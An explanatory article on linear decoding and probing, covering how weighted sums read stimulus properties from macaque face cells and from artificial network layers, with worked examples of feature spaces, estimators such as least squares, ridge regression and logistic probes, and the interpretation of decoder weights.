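# Linear decoding of neural representations: reading stimuli from learned axes in brains and artificial networks

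## Populations as points and stimuli as projections

Linear decoding estimates a property of a stimulus from the joint activity of many neurons. An experimenter records how strongly each neuron responds, multiplies each response by a fixed weight and adds up the products. With well-chosen weights, the sum follows the property closely. For example, it might rise as the face shown to a monkey gets wider. Researchers use the same arithmetic on artificial neural networks, where it is called linear probing and has become a standard way to look for information inside image classifiers and language models.

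Linear decoding owes much of its reputation to research on faces. In *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) reconstructed the faces that macaques were viewing from weighted sums of the activity of about 200 neurons, and the reconstructions closely resembled the originals. Geometrically, each weighted sum is a projection of the population's activity onto an axis. Such a projection can succeed because the brain itself describes faces along the directions the experimenters found, but it can also succeed for other reasons, and the same ambiguity arises in artificial networks. The central question about the method is therefore what a successful projection shows about the system that produced the activity.

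### Activity space

Suppose two neurons, A and B, respond to a picture of a face by firing 17 and 15 spikes per second. The pair (17, 15) is a point on a graph with A's rate on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. A third neuron would add a third axis, and the response of a population of n neurons is a point in n dimensions. This space is called activity space, and it has one axis per unit, where a unit is a neuron in a brain or an artificial neuron in a network layer. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) treats each glimpse of the world as a point in a space of about a million dimensions, because about a million ganglion cells carry signals out of the retina.

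A readout direction is an arrow in activity space, which is to say a list of weights, one for each unit. Take the weights (1, −1). The dot product of the response with this direction is 1 × 17 + (−1) × 15 = 2. On the graph paper, the same operation drops a perpendicular from the point onto the line through the arrow and measures how far along the line it lands. (The dot product equals that distance times the arrow's length, here √2, so the distance itself is about 1.41.)

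Many different responses have the same projection. If both neurons fire three more spikes per second, the point moves to (20, 18) and the dot product is still 2. The displacement (3, 3) is at a right angle to (1, −1), since 3 − 3 = 0, and movement at a right angle to the arrow does not change the projection. These directions form the null space, which is a line for two units and has 199 dimensions for 200 units. A single projection of 200 units is therefore one number, and changes in the other 199 dimensions do not affect it, however large or important those changes are.

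A linear classifier sorts stimuli into two classes by comparing their projections with a threshold, for example labeling those above it "cat" and those below it "dog". The boundary between the classes is a flat surface, or hyperplane, perpendicular to the readout direction.

### Feature space and preferred axes

A stimulus can be a point too. Describe each face by two numbers, its width and its brightness, both measured as departures from an average face. The space with one coordinate per stimulus property is feature space. Now suppose that A fires at 10 + 3 × width + 1 × brightness, and B at 10 + 2 × width + 1 × brightness. Three faces then give these responses:

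| Face | Width | Brightness | Unit A | Unit B | Projection onto (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | 17 | 14 | 3 |

The coefficients (3, 1) are A's preferred axis, the direction in feature space along which its response changes. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024) defines a face cell's preferred axis as the vector **c** in r = **c**·**f** + c₀, where r is the cell's response, **f** the list of features and c₀ a constant. In this model, the unit computes a projection and has its own null space. Faces 1 and 3 look different but drive A equally because the step between them, (1, −3), is orthogonal to (3, 1). Unit B has a different preferred axis, and its rate drops from 15 to 14 across the same step.

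A unit's preferred axis has one number per feature, while a feature's readout direction has one number per unit. The two are easy to confuse because both are vectors used in dot products, but a unit's entry in the readout direction and the feature's entry in the preferred axis can have opposite signs. In the table, projecting onto (1, −1) gives the width of every face exactly. B's weight in this readout is negative, even though B fires more for wider faces, because brightness raises both rates equally and subtracting B from A cancels it.

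### The encoding model and its inverse

For a whole population, Chang and Tsao write the relation as

R = SF + C

where R is the list of unit responses, F the list of feature values and C the list of constant offsets. S is a table of coefficients with one row per unit, and each row is that unit's preferred axis. This is an encoding model: it predicts responses from stimulus features. A decoding model runs the other way and predicts features from responses. When S has an inverse, subtracting C and multiplying by that inverse gives the decoder:

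F = S⁻¹(R − C)

In the example, S has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 1). The rows of its inverse, (1, −1) and (−2, 3), are the readout directions for width and brightness. Face 1 gave the response (17, 15), and subtracting the offset of 10 from each number leaves (7, 5). The decoded width is 7 − 5 = 2 and the decoded brightness is −14 + 15 = 1, which match the face's actual values. S can be inverted only because A and B have different preferred axes. If both had the axis (3, 1), they would always respond identically, and no choice of weights could separate width from brightness.

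Real populations usually have more units than the description has features. Chang and Tsao recorded 205 cells and described faces by 50 numbers, so their S would have 205 rows and 50 columns and no ordinary inverse. Without noise, the responses would lie on a flat 50-dimensional sheet inside the 205-dimensional activity space. Noise pushes them off the sheet, and the natural remedy is least squares, which picks the features whose predicted response is nearest to the observed one: F = (SᵀS)⁻¹Sᵀ(R − C), where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. An experimenter can also skip S and use regression to fit the weights from responses to features directly, as Chang and Tsao did.

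Weights fitted in this way reflect the noise as well as the signal. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) describe a case with two measured channels. The first carries a signal plus noise, and the second carries only noise that is correlated with the noise in the first. The best decoder puts a substantial negative weight on the second channel, because subtracting it reduces the noise in the first. Anyone who took the weights to show where the signal is would wrongly conclude that the second channel carries it.

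The Haufe transformation is a standard way to correct decoder weights so that they show where the signal is. It multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the responses and divides by the variance of the decoded variable. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity. Suppose the first channel records signal plus noise, the second records only the same noise, and signal and noise are uncorrelated, each with variance 1. The covariance matrix then has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by the decoder's weights, (1, −1), gives (1, 0). The zero correctly shows that the second channel carries no signal, though (1, −1) remains the right direction for reading the signal out.

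An encoding model must account for everything that makes a unit fire, but a decoder for face width can be perfect even if width accounts for very little of the population's activity. Encoding and decoding also differ in causal direction. When pictures cause neural responses, a decoder goes from effect to cause, so it cannot describe how the brain processed the picture. As Kriegeskorte and Douglas put it, "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation". *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology*, by contrast, gives movements as a case where decoding goes from cause to effect, because the neural activity drives the movement being decoded.

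### Artificial networks

An artificial neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit uses its own weights to compute a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and their units' outputs for a given input are called activations. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs suit the task. A frozen network is one whose weights no longer change. A hidden layer of 2,048 units has a 2,048-dimensional activity space, and each input picture is a point in that space. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own point at every layer.

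Decoding is much easier in an artificial network than in a brain. The experimenter can read every unit in a layer at once, and the same input usually gives the same activations each time, whereas Chang and Tsao had to pool neurons recorded one after another. An artificial unit also projects its input onto an axis by construction, but that axis lies in the activity space of the layer below. The unit is not guaranteed to have a preferred axis in a feature space that a person would choose, such as one of face widths and brightnesses.

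### Measuring how well a decoder works

A decoder with many weights can fit its training data even if the responses are pure noise. With 200 units and 100 faces, least squares can generally find weights that reproduce all 100 widths exactly. Researchers therefore score the decoder on held-out data, which they did not use to fit the weights. Cross-validation holds out each part of a dataset in turn. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, a 2026 study, splits its images into thirds, predicts each third from the other two, and repeats this for 20 different splits.

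The choice of which data to hold out for testing matters as much as holding data out at all. Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine a decoder that learns to tell particular photographs of cats from particular photographs of dogs. It would probably pass a test on new recordings of responses to the same photographs, even if the recordings came from the retina, which does not sort animals by species. Only a test on different cats and dogs gives evidence about whether the categories separate. Transfer is a harder test, which measures how well a decoder trained on data from one condition performs on data from another.

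For a continuous property such as width, the usual score is explained variance, or R². It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the mean, and scores on held-out data can be negative. R² also measures how well encoding models predict unit responses. Trial-to-trial noise in those responses keeps even a perfect model below 1, and the largest share of variance that any model could explain is called the noise ceiling.

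Correlation is less strict than R² because it depends only on whether predictions and true values rise and fall together along a straight line. If the true widths are 1, 2 and 3 and the decoder returns 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, but R² is −6.

For two-way classification, accuracy has to be compared with chance and depends on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. If two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negative cases score 0.5 and 0.2, the positive case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75; guessing would give 0.5 on average. Adding 10 to every score would not change the AUROC, but a classifier that kept its threshold at 0.45 would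 now call every case positive. A classifier can therefore have a high AUROC in a new condition and still give useless yes-or-no answers.

### From temporal cortex to network layers

In *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* (2005), Hung, Kreiman and colleagues trained linear classifiers on recordings from a late stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. Two monkeys viewed 77 objects from eight categories. With 256 recording sites, the classifiers identified the category correctly on 94 percent of held-out presentations (chance was 12.5 percent) and the individual object on 72 percent (chance was 1.3 percent). Classifiers trained on objects at one size and position lost less than 10 percent of their performance when the objects appeared at a different size or position. More complicated classifiers did no better once the recorded population was reasonably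 large. Hung and colleagues noted that a downstream neuron could easily compute the weighted sum a linear classifier uses, but that the result does not imply that the brain does so.

A decade later, Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, compared neural readouts with human behaviour. They gave about 100 people 64 recognition tests and examined which kind of readout predicted the pattern of easy and hard tests. Weighted sums of firing rates from monkey inferior temporal cortex predicted it, while readouts from V4, an earlier visual area, did so poorly. This is better evidence than decoding accuracy alone, but it is still only a match between two sets of scores, one from monkey neurons and the other from human behaviour.

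Alain and Bengio (2016) named the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a separate classifier to each layer of a network and kept it from affecting the network's own training. For a layer with activations h, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b). Each row of W is a readout direction for one class, b holds the offsets, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. In ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error on validation images fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block of layers.

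That fall comes from a better format, not from added information, since no layer can hold more information about the picture than the layer before it. DiCarlo and Cox had made the same point about vision. The responses to two faces can lie in activity space like two sheets of paper crumpled together, which never touch but can't be divided with a flat cut. A linear decoder measures how far the system has untangled the responses so that a flat cut can separate them.

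In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) try to explain why linear readout should succeed in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They argue that transformers pass information along through linear maps, so any feature that such a map reads must stay in a fixed subspace. Their theorem assumes linear decodability, so their case rests mostly on their experiment. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear final stage in place of the usual linear one. The network reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear probe reached about 20 percent on the same hidden states that the final stage read.

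Alain and Bengio's first experiments, on pictures of handwritten digits, showed the opposite mismatch. The layers of their untrained network, with random weights, reduced the probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent.

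## Choosing the coordinates in which stimuli are described

To use the equation R = SF + C, an experimenter must first turn each stimulus into a list of numbers, F. There are many ways to do this for a face, and a unit whose response is linear in one description can look nonlinear in another.

In a strip of five pixels, a single dark pixel can stand for an eye with position x, from 1 to 5, and darkness d. A unit that fires at 10 + 2x responds to position but not to darkness. If the experimenter describes each strip by the pair (x, d), the unit is linear, with the preferred axis (2, 0).

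If we describe the same strips by their five pixel values, the unit looks nonlinear. Any weighted sum of the pixels equals d times the weight at position x. With the weights (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), for example, the sum is 4 both for an eye of darkness 1 at pixel 4 and for an eye of darkness 2 at pixel 2. No other weights match the unit's response either, because doubling the darkness doubles the sum but leaves the response unchanged.

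An invertible linear change of coordinates changes the coefficients of a least-squares model but not its predictions. Unit A in the earlier example fired at 10 + 3 × width + 1 × brightness. An experimenter who recorded only the sum and difference of width and brightness could write the same response as 10 + 2 × sum + 1 × difference. Two feature spaces can therefore fit a unit differently only if one has a dimension that the other lacks, or if they are related by a nonlinear transformation.

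### Building the face space

Chang and Tsao used an active appearance model, a technique from computer graphics and computer vision that separates where the parts of a face are from what they look like. Using frontal photographs of 200 people, they marked 58 landmarks on each face by hand, tracing its outline and the features inside it. Each landmark has a horizontal and a vertical position, so 116 numbers describe the shape of a face.

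Chang and Tsao averaged the landmark positions over all 200 people to get a mean shape, then smoothly warped each photograph until its landmarks matched the mean positions. A given pixel then shows the same part of the face in every warped picture, so the picture's 17,304 pixel intensities describe the face's appearance separately from its shape.

These lists are far too long to fit to a neuron, so Chang and Tsao shortened them with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at a right angle to it, and so on. If **x** is a face's list of numbers, **m** the average list and **u**₁, **u**₂, … the directions, each scaled to length 1, the face's coordinate on direction k is

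fₖ = **u**ₖ·(**x** − **m**)

and the first 25 coordinates give the approximation

**x** ≈ **m** + f₁**u**₁ + … + f₂₅**u**₂₅.

Chang and Tsao ran PCA separately on the landmark positions and on the warped pictures and kept 25 components of each, for a total of 50 dimensions. Most components change several parts of the face at once. The first shape component, for instance, changes the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes.

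A computer can also reverse the procedure to turn any 50 numbers into a face. It adds the appearance components to the average face, then moves the landmarks to the positions that the shape components specify. Chang and Tsao drew 2,000 random points from a distribution modelled on the real faces and turned each into a picture for the monkeys to view. They also removed the small chance correlations between coordinates and rescaled the coordinates so that shape and appearance had equal total variance.

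These coordinates describe pictures, so they can be used to study any system that responds to pictures. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* rebuilt the 50-dimensional space from another set of photographs with landmarks and used it to examine the units of artificial networks.

### Other descriptions of the same faces

"Eigenfaces" are the principal components of face images, computed from the original pixels without landmarks or warping. If one five-pixel strip has an eye at pixel 2 and another has an eye at pixel 4, averaging them in pixel coordinates gives two half-dark eyes, whereas averaging them in shape coordinates gives one eye at pixel 3. Eigenfaces look blurred for the same reason, and mixing them produces ghostly double features.

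Three-dimensional face models take the separation further. As *2D vs. 3D Deformable Face Models* (2007) explains, researchers build active appearance models from ordinary images and 3D morphable models from range scans, which record the depth of the face's surface. In a 3D model, the angle of the head and the direction of the light can be settings of a simulated camera and lamp, so the face coordinates describe only the face.

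An experimenter can also take the features from a network. AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs, has a late layer, fc6, with 4,096 units. Passing every stimulus through the network and applying PCA to that layer's activations gives a space of, say, 60 dimensions. This method needs no landmarks and works for chairs and dogs as well as faces, but the coordinates have no obvious meaning, and there is no simple way to turn a point back into a picture.

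Generative networks produce images from a short list of numbers. *Replicating Active Appearance Model by Generator Network* (2018) trained one on faces made by an active appearance model. The numbers the network assigned to each face correlated highly with the shape and appearance coordinates used to make it. A network can therefore recover something close to the hand-built coordinates from pictures alone, at least when those coordinates generated the pictures.

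The simplest description of a stimulus is a label. For example, an experimenter studying a language model might label each sentence only as true (1) or false (0). Fitting a unit's response to this label by least squares gives a slope equal to the mean response to true sentences minus the mean response to false ones. This fit cannot reveal a nonlinear code, because a straight line can always pass through the two means. The label also omits the length, topic and wording of the sentences.

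### How much the choice matters for face cells

Chang and Tsao compared three of these descriptions as encoding models of the same macaque face cells. They fitted each model to the responses to 1,900 faces and tested it on 100 others, which they had shown ten times as often to reduce noise. For the shape and appearance features and for the Eigenfaces, the model projected each face onto one axis and passed the result through a cubic polynomial. The third set of features came from a network they had trained to recognise 500 people from nine views and at nine image positions, which it did with an error below 1 percent. They fitted the cells' responses by linear regression on randomly chosen units from the network's final layer.

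| Features | Number used | Response variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and appearance | 50 | 56.9% |
| Eigenfaces | 50 | 29.9% |
| Eigenfaces | 100 | 31.1% |
| Eigenfaces | 200 | 22.8% |
| Identity-network units | 52 | 30.2% |
| Identity-network units | 100 | 26.5% |
| Identity-network units | 200 | 17.7% |

The noise ceiling was 71.1 percent, so the shape and appearance features reached 80 percent of it, and the other two sets reached less than half. On the same faces, an exemplar model built on the shape and appearance features did worse than the axis model but better than the models built on the other two sets, so the choice of features mattered more here than the choice between an axis model and an exemplar model.

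The comparison slightly favored the 50 shape and appearance numbers, because Chang and Tsao had generated every stimulus from them. Those numbers described each picture completely, while 50 Eigenfaces could only approximate it. Doubling the number of Eigenfaces gained about one percentage point, which suggests that missing detail was not their main weakness, though overfitting may have hidden a larger gain. The network was also at a disadvantage, because drawing 52 of its 500 units at random discarded much of what the layer represents. The first 52 principal components would have kept as much of the layer's variance as 52 numbers can.

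Chang, Egger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining face representation in the primate brain using different computational models*, used photographs of real faces so that the stimuli would not favor the active appearance model. They recorded from the anterior medial face patch (AM), the last of a chain of regions in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex that respond strongly to faces, and compared how well a large number of models explained the responses. The active appearance model still did better than all the others except CORnet-Z, a network trained to classify objects other than faces. It tied with CORnet-Z on some sets of images and did better on others.

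That result supports the face model but also limits what we can conclude from its success. On some images, a network with no training on faces predicted the cells' responses as well as a description designed only for faces. Weighted sums of two very differently derived sets of features can evidently predict the same cells, so a good fit does not establish that the brain computes either set.

Networks trained specifically to identify faces did poorly, which Chang and colleagues called surprising. They traced much of the poor performance to properties unrelated to identity, such as illumination, which changes the responses of AM cells more than it changes the units of these networks. Training a network to give the same answer for the same person in any light favors discarding information about the lighting, and a weighted sum of the network's features cannot recover information they no longer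 contain. Jiahui et al. (2023), in *Modeling naturalistic face processing in humans with deep convolutional neural networks*, found a similar pattern in human brain scans. The intermediate layers of face-trained networks matched brain responses to moving faces, but the later layers, which isolate identity, did not.

For a finer comparison, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested whether single cells line up with single coordinates in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*. They used a β-VAE, a generative network that compresses each image into the values of a few units and learns to rebuild the image from them. An extra penalty, weighted by the number β, pushes those units to vary independently. When the network is trained on faces, the units come to track properties such as hairstyle, age or whether the person is smiling.

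Higgins and colleagues used the AM recordings from the comparison of face models, which cover 159 neurons and 2,100 photographs. For each neuron, they measured how far a single unit of the network, rather than a mixture of many, accounted for its firing. The β-VAE scored higher than every other model they compared, including the active appearance model, PCA and a large face-recognition network. When they replaced the neurons' responses with linear mixtures of them, the match became significantly worse. Ordinary regression can't detect this difference, because it fits equally well after any invertible mixing of the features. The match is evidence about which axes the cells use, while the percentages in the table show only whether the space contains the right information.

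Feature spaces are harder to tell apart using human judgments. *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance* compared pixels, Eigenfaces, an active appearance model, a 3D model and several deep networks as predictors of how different two faces look to people. Networks trained on quite different tasks all predicted the judgments well. With randomly chosen faces, models built on very different principles can all approach the human noise ceiling, so telling them apart requires faces on which their predictions differ.

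### What the chosen space hides

A decoder can return only the properties that its feature space contains. Chang and Tsao built theirs using only human faces with neutral expressions, and they noted that monkey faces or expressive ones would probably add axes. Even if face cells carried a lot of information about smiles, an experiment in this space would not detect it, because no stimulus smiled and no coordinate represented smiling. To study profile views, they had to build another 50-dimensional space from side-on photographs of the same people and use linear regression to match its coordinates to the frontal ones.

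The choice of space also affects how realistic a reconstruction looks. Almost any point within the normal range of this face space gives a realistic face, so a decoder that returned random coordinates from that range would still produce a plausible portrait. Because the realism comes from the face model, only the resemblance to the face the monkey saw is evidence about the neurons.

Nor does a linear fit mean that the path from picture to response is linear. Writing the extraction of features as a function φ, the full model is

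R = Sφ(image) + C

and only the last step is linear. In Chang and Tsao's experiment, φ includes a person marking 58 points and a computer warping the picture, neither of which is a weighted sum of pixels. With AlexNet features, φ is a stack of nonlinear layers trained on a large collection of photographs. A sufficiently flexible φ would make the claim of linearity empty: if φ returned the cell's own response, the fit would be perfect and would explain nothing.

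Chang and Tsao responded to the worry that their choice of axes was lucky. They argued that few descriptions of faces make every point a realistic face, and that most methods that achieve this align landmarks first and then apply PCA separately to shape and appearance. They also pointed out that a brain doesn't need to literally warp images, because artificial networks can learn to find landmarks, and intensities measured around the landmarks approximate the appearance features. These arguments make the face space a reasonable hypothesis about what the cells represent, but they don't explain how the brain computes φ, which is most of what vision involves.

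### Checks before estimating any direction

Some faults in a feature space are easier to find before fitting than after, and the first to check for is missing information about the stimuli. Rebuilding the stimuli from their coordinates shows what the description has lost. Chang and Tsao rebuilt their photographs from 50 dimensions, and the results strongly resembled the originals. When no reconstruction is possible, as with a label or a network layer, the experimenter has to list the properties that vary among the stimuli and check which of them the coordinates express. PCA needs particular care because it ranks components by how much the stimuli vary along them, which may have little to do with what the units respond to. Gaze direction, for example, changes few pixels and could easily fall among the discarded components.

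Researchers need to check for correlations between features in the stimuli they use. Principal components are uncorrelated in the dataset that produced them, but they can be correlated in a new sample or a subset of the old one, which can bias an estimated axis. Labels are more prone to this problem. For example, if the true sentences in a set tend to be shorter than the false ones, a unit that responds to length will appear to respond to truth.

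The number of stimuli limits how many dimensions a model can use without overfitting. Chang and Tsao had 1,900 training faces, or 38 for each of their 50 dimensions. With 200 Eigenfaces they had only 9.5 per dimension, and the explained variance fell from 31.1 to 22.8 percent, even though the larger set contained every feature of the smaller one, because the extra weights fitted noise in the training responses. Using all 4,096 units of AlexNet's fc6 layer would have given the model more weights than faces, which is why experimenters reduce such layers to a few dozen components. They can choose the number of components by comparing fits on held-out stimuli, as long as they keep another set for the final score.

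## Estimating a direction from data

A unit's preferred axis and a feature's readout direction are both lists of weights, and the same few formulas can estimate either. An experimenter estimates a preferred axis using the stimulus features as inputs and one unit's response as the target, and a readout direction using the responses of all the units as inputs and one feature as the target. The formulas differ mainly in how they handle correlations among the inputs, and people often misread directions because they overlook those correlations.

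### The response-weighted average

The simplest estimate of a preferred axis is the average stimulus, with each stimulus weighted by the response it caused:

**a** = (r₁**f**₁ + … + rₙ**f**ₙ) / (r₁ + … + rₙ)

Here **f**ᵢ lists the features of stimulus i, each measured relative to its mean, and rᵢ is the unit's response to that stimulus. If a cell fires more to wide faces, those faces get more weight and the average shifts toward greater width. Neuroscientists call this the spike-triggered average, because weighting stimuli by spike count is equivalent to averaging the stimuli that preceded each spike.

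Suppose the unit is perfectly linear, with r = **w**·**f** + c, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features. With enough stimuli, the mean of r**f** approaches

E[r**f**] = E[**ff**ᵀ]**w** + cE[**f**] = Σ**w**

because the features have mean zero. The mean response is c, so the response-weighted average approaches Σ**w**/c. It points along **w** only if Σ**w** is a multiple of **w**, which is to say that **w** is an eigenvector of Σ.

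Suppose a unit with **w** = (1, 3) responds to two uncorrelated features with variances 9 and 1. Multiplying **w** by Σ gives the estimate (9, 3). The unit is three times as sensitive to the second feature as to the first, but the estimate gives the first feature three times the weight of the second. The projection 9f₁ + 3f₂ has variance 738, the true response has variance 18, and their covariance is 90, so their correlation is 90/√(738 × 18), or about 0.78. An experimenter would find that the estimated axis explains 61 percent of the response variance and might attribute the rest to noise or a nonlinear code, although the unit follows the axis model exactly.

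Whitening the features prevents this error. Whitening rescales the features, and rotates them if they are correlated, so that Σ becomes the identity matrix. Every vector is an eigenvector of the identity matrix. In the example, the whitened features are g₁ = f₁/3 and g₂ = f₂, the response is 3g₁ + 3g₂ + c, and the average correctly points along (3, 3). Dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its original feature gives the weights on the original features, (1, 3).

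Principal components are uncorrelated but have unequal variances unless someone rescales them, so the average is biased toward the leading components. Dong, Sun and Hu (2019) used this average to estimate each unit's axis in *Face representation by deep learning*, and this bias could contribute to the failed axis fits they reported for face-recognition networks.

The average also works for many nonlinear units. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues give two conditions for a unit with a single axis in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*. The stimuli must be spherically symmetric, meaning that their distribution is the same in every direction, and the nonlinearity must shift the mean of the weighted stimuli. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) explains the first condition by pairing each stimulus with its mirror image across the axis, which is equally likely and causes the same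 response. The components perpendicular to **w** therefore cancel in the average, leaving only the component along **w**.

If the features are Gaussian but correlated, multiplying the average by Σ⁻¹ restores the axis, a correction that *Learning quadratic receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* (2012) describes. Photographs are not Gaussian, and for a nonlinear unit the correction can then fail even with unlimited data, as *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* shows. Its alternative is to search for the direction whose projection carries the most information about the spikes. In a simulation with about 50,000 spikes, the search returned a direction whose cosine with the true one was 0.92. (The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles.)

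Some units respond equally to opposite stimuli, so the response-weighted average of the stimuli misses their axis. If r = (**w**·**f**)², the stimuli **f** and −**f** receive the same weight and cancel. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* reports a correlation of only 0.061 between the average and the true axis in a simulation of such a unit. Least squares also fails, because the response has no linear trend. The variance of the weighted stimuli does reveal the axis. For independent Gaussian features with variance 1, weighting by this response raises the variance along **w** to 3 and leaves it at 1 in every perpendicular direction. In the same simulation, the leading direction of the change in covariance had a correlation of 0.989 with the true axis.

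### Least squares, ridge regression and partial least squares

Let X be a table with one row per stimulus and one column per input, and let **y** be the list of target values, with the mean subtracted from **y** and from each column of X. *Estimating smooth and sparse neural receptive fields with a flexible spline basis* (2021) gives both Xᵀ**y**/n, which is the response-weighted average up to scale, and its whitened version, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ**y**. The second formula is ordinary least squares. In the example, Xᵀ**y**/n approaches (9, 3), and multiplying by the inverse covariance divides the entries by 9 and 1, which gives (1, 3).

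An experimenter who can choose the stimuli can avoid inverting the input covariance matrix by showing white noise. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) does this with artificial networks, for example by averaging the noise patterns that a network classifies as a given digit. When the stimuli are faces or sentences, the inputs are nearly always correlated, so least squares is the natural choice.

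The inverse makes least squares fragile, however. If the inputs have a variance of only 0.01 along some direction, the formula multiplies whatever it finds there by 100, including noise. Ridge regression limits this by adding a constant λ to every variance before inverting:

**w** = (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ**y**/n

where I is the identity matrix. Equivalently, it minimizes the mean squared error plus λ times the squared length of **w**. In the running example, the estimate is (9/(9 + λ), 3/(1 + λ)), and a larger penalty changes its direction as well as its length:

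| Penalty λ | Estimated weights | Correlation with the true response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | (1, 3) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.9, 1.5) | 0.96 |
| 9 | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.83 |
| Very large | along (9, 3) | 0.78 |

As the penalty grows, the ridge regression direction thus moves from the least-squares direction toward the response-weighted average. A penalty that improves predictions from noisy data also tilts the direction toward high-variance inputs. Standardizing the inputs (dividing each by its standard deviation) removes the tilt in this example, but not when the inputs are correlated.

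Partial least squares covers the same range in steps. It first projects the inputs onto the direction Xᵀ**y**, whose projection has the highest covariance with the target among all directions of the same length. It then removes from the inputs what that projection accounts for, finds the next direction in the same way, and predicts the target from all the projections, called components. The estimate is the response-weighted average with one component and becomes least squares with as many components as inputs. In the example, two components are enough to recover (1, 3).

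Neuroscientists use partial least squares when the features come from a large network layer. In *Distinct attentional characteristics of neurons with visual feature coding*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had 160 images and far more features. They found significant axes in 32 percent of the units analyzed in TE, a late part of the inferior temporal cortex, and in 18 percent of those in V4. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted axes to recordings from electrodes in patients who viewed 500 images. They tested the fits against permuted data. This check is necessary because a model with this many inputs can fit almost any data.

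### Directions from labels

When the target is a label, such as true or false, the simplest readout direction is the difference of class means, **μ**₁ − **μ**₀. This difference is proportional to the response-weighted average, Xᵀ**y**/n, with activations as the inputs and labels as the target. If a share p of the examples has label 1, that average is the covariance between the activations and the label, which equals p(1 − p)(**μ**₁ − **μ**₀).

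The difference of means requires no matrix inverse and has no settings to tune, so it suits small datasets. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) computes a French-versus-English direction from only 30 sentence pairs. It subtracts the English activation from the French one within each pair and averages the results. If the paired sentences have the same meaning, the subtraction also removes much of the activation that depends on their topic.

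Logistic regression is the usual choice for linear probes. It turns the projection into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + b)), and picks the weights that minimize

J = −mean[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (α/2)|**w**|²

The first term is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label, and the second penalizes long weight vectors. If a flat boundary separates the training classes perfectly, there is no best solution without the penalty, because lengthening a separating **w** always pushes the probabilities closer to 0 or 1 and makes the first term smaller. As the penalty becomes very strong, the direction of **w** approaches the difference between the class means.

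In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used this objective to study language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They copied one hidden state at a time from the written reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labeled the state 1 if that run gave the right answer. Probes trained to predict the label reached a mean AUROC of 0.84 across 25 tasks in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

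| Estimator | Formula | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Response-weighted average | Xᵀ**y**/n | Whitened features or white-noise stimuli |
| Least squares | (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ**y** | Many more stimuli than inputs |
| Ridge regression | (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ**y**/n | Strongly correlated inputs or few stimuli |
| Partial least squares | Xᵀ**y** first, then repeated on the remainder | Thousands of inputs and a few hundred stimuli |
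| Difference of class means | **μ**₁ − **μ**₀ | Labels with few examples |
| Logistic regression | Minimum of J | Labels, when accurate classification matters most |

### Readout weights and activation patterns

In feature space, the response-weighted average gives Σ**w**, but the experimenter wants **w**. The corresponding mistake in activity space is to fit a readout **w** and interpret it as Σ**w**, by assuming that units with large weights carry the signal.

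The earlier example of two channels, x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise, shows where the misleading weights come from. The covariance of the channels with the signal is (1, 0), and the inverse of their covariance matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying this inverse by (1, 0) gives the least-squares weights (1, −1), so x₂ gets a weight of −1 although it contains no signal.

A linear classifier can give more weight to a channel without signal than to one with it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, constructed two classes with means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so that only the first channel distinguished them. The noise in the two channels was negatively correlated, and the best classifier had weights proportional to (1, 2). Its output correlated with the class label at 0.92, compared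 with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

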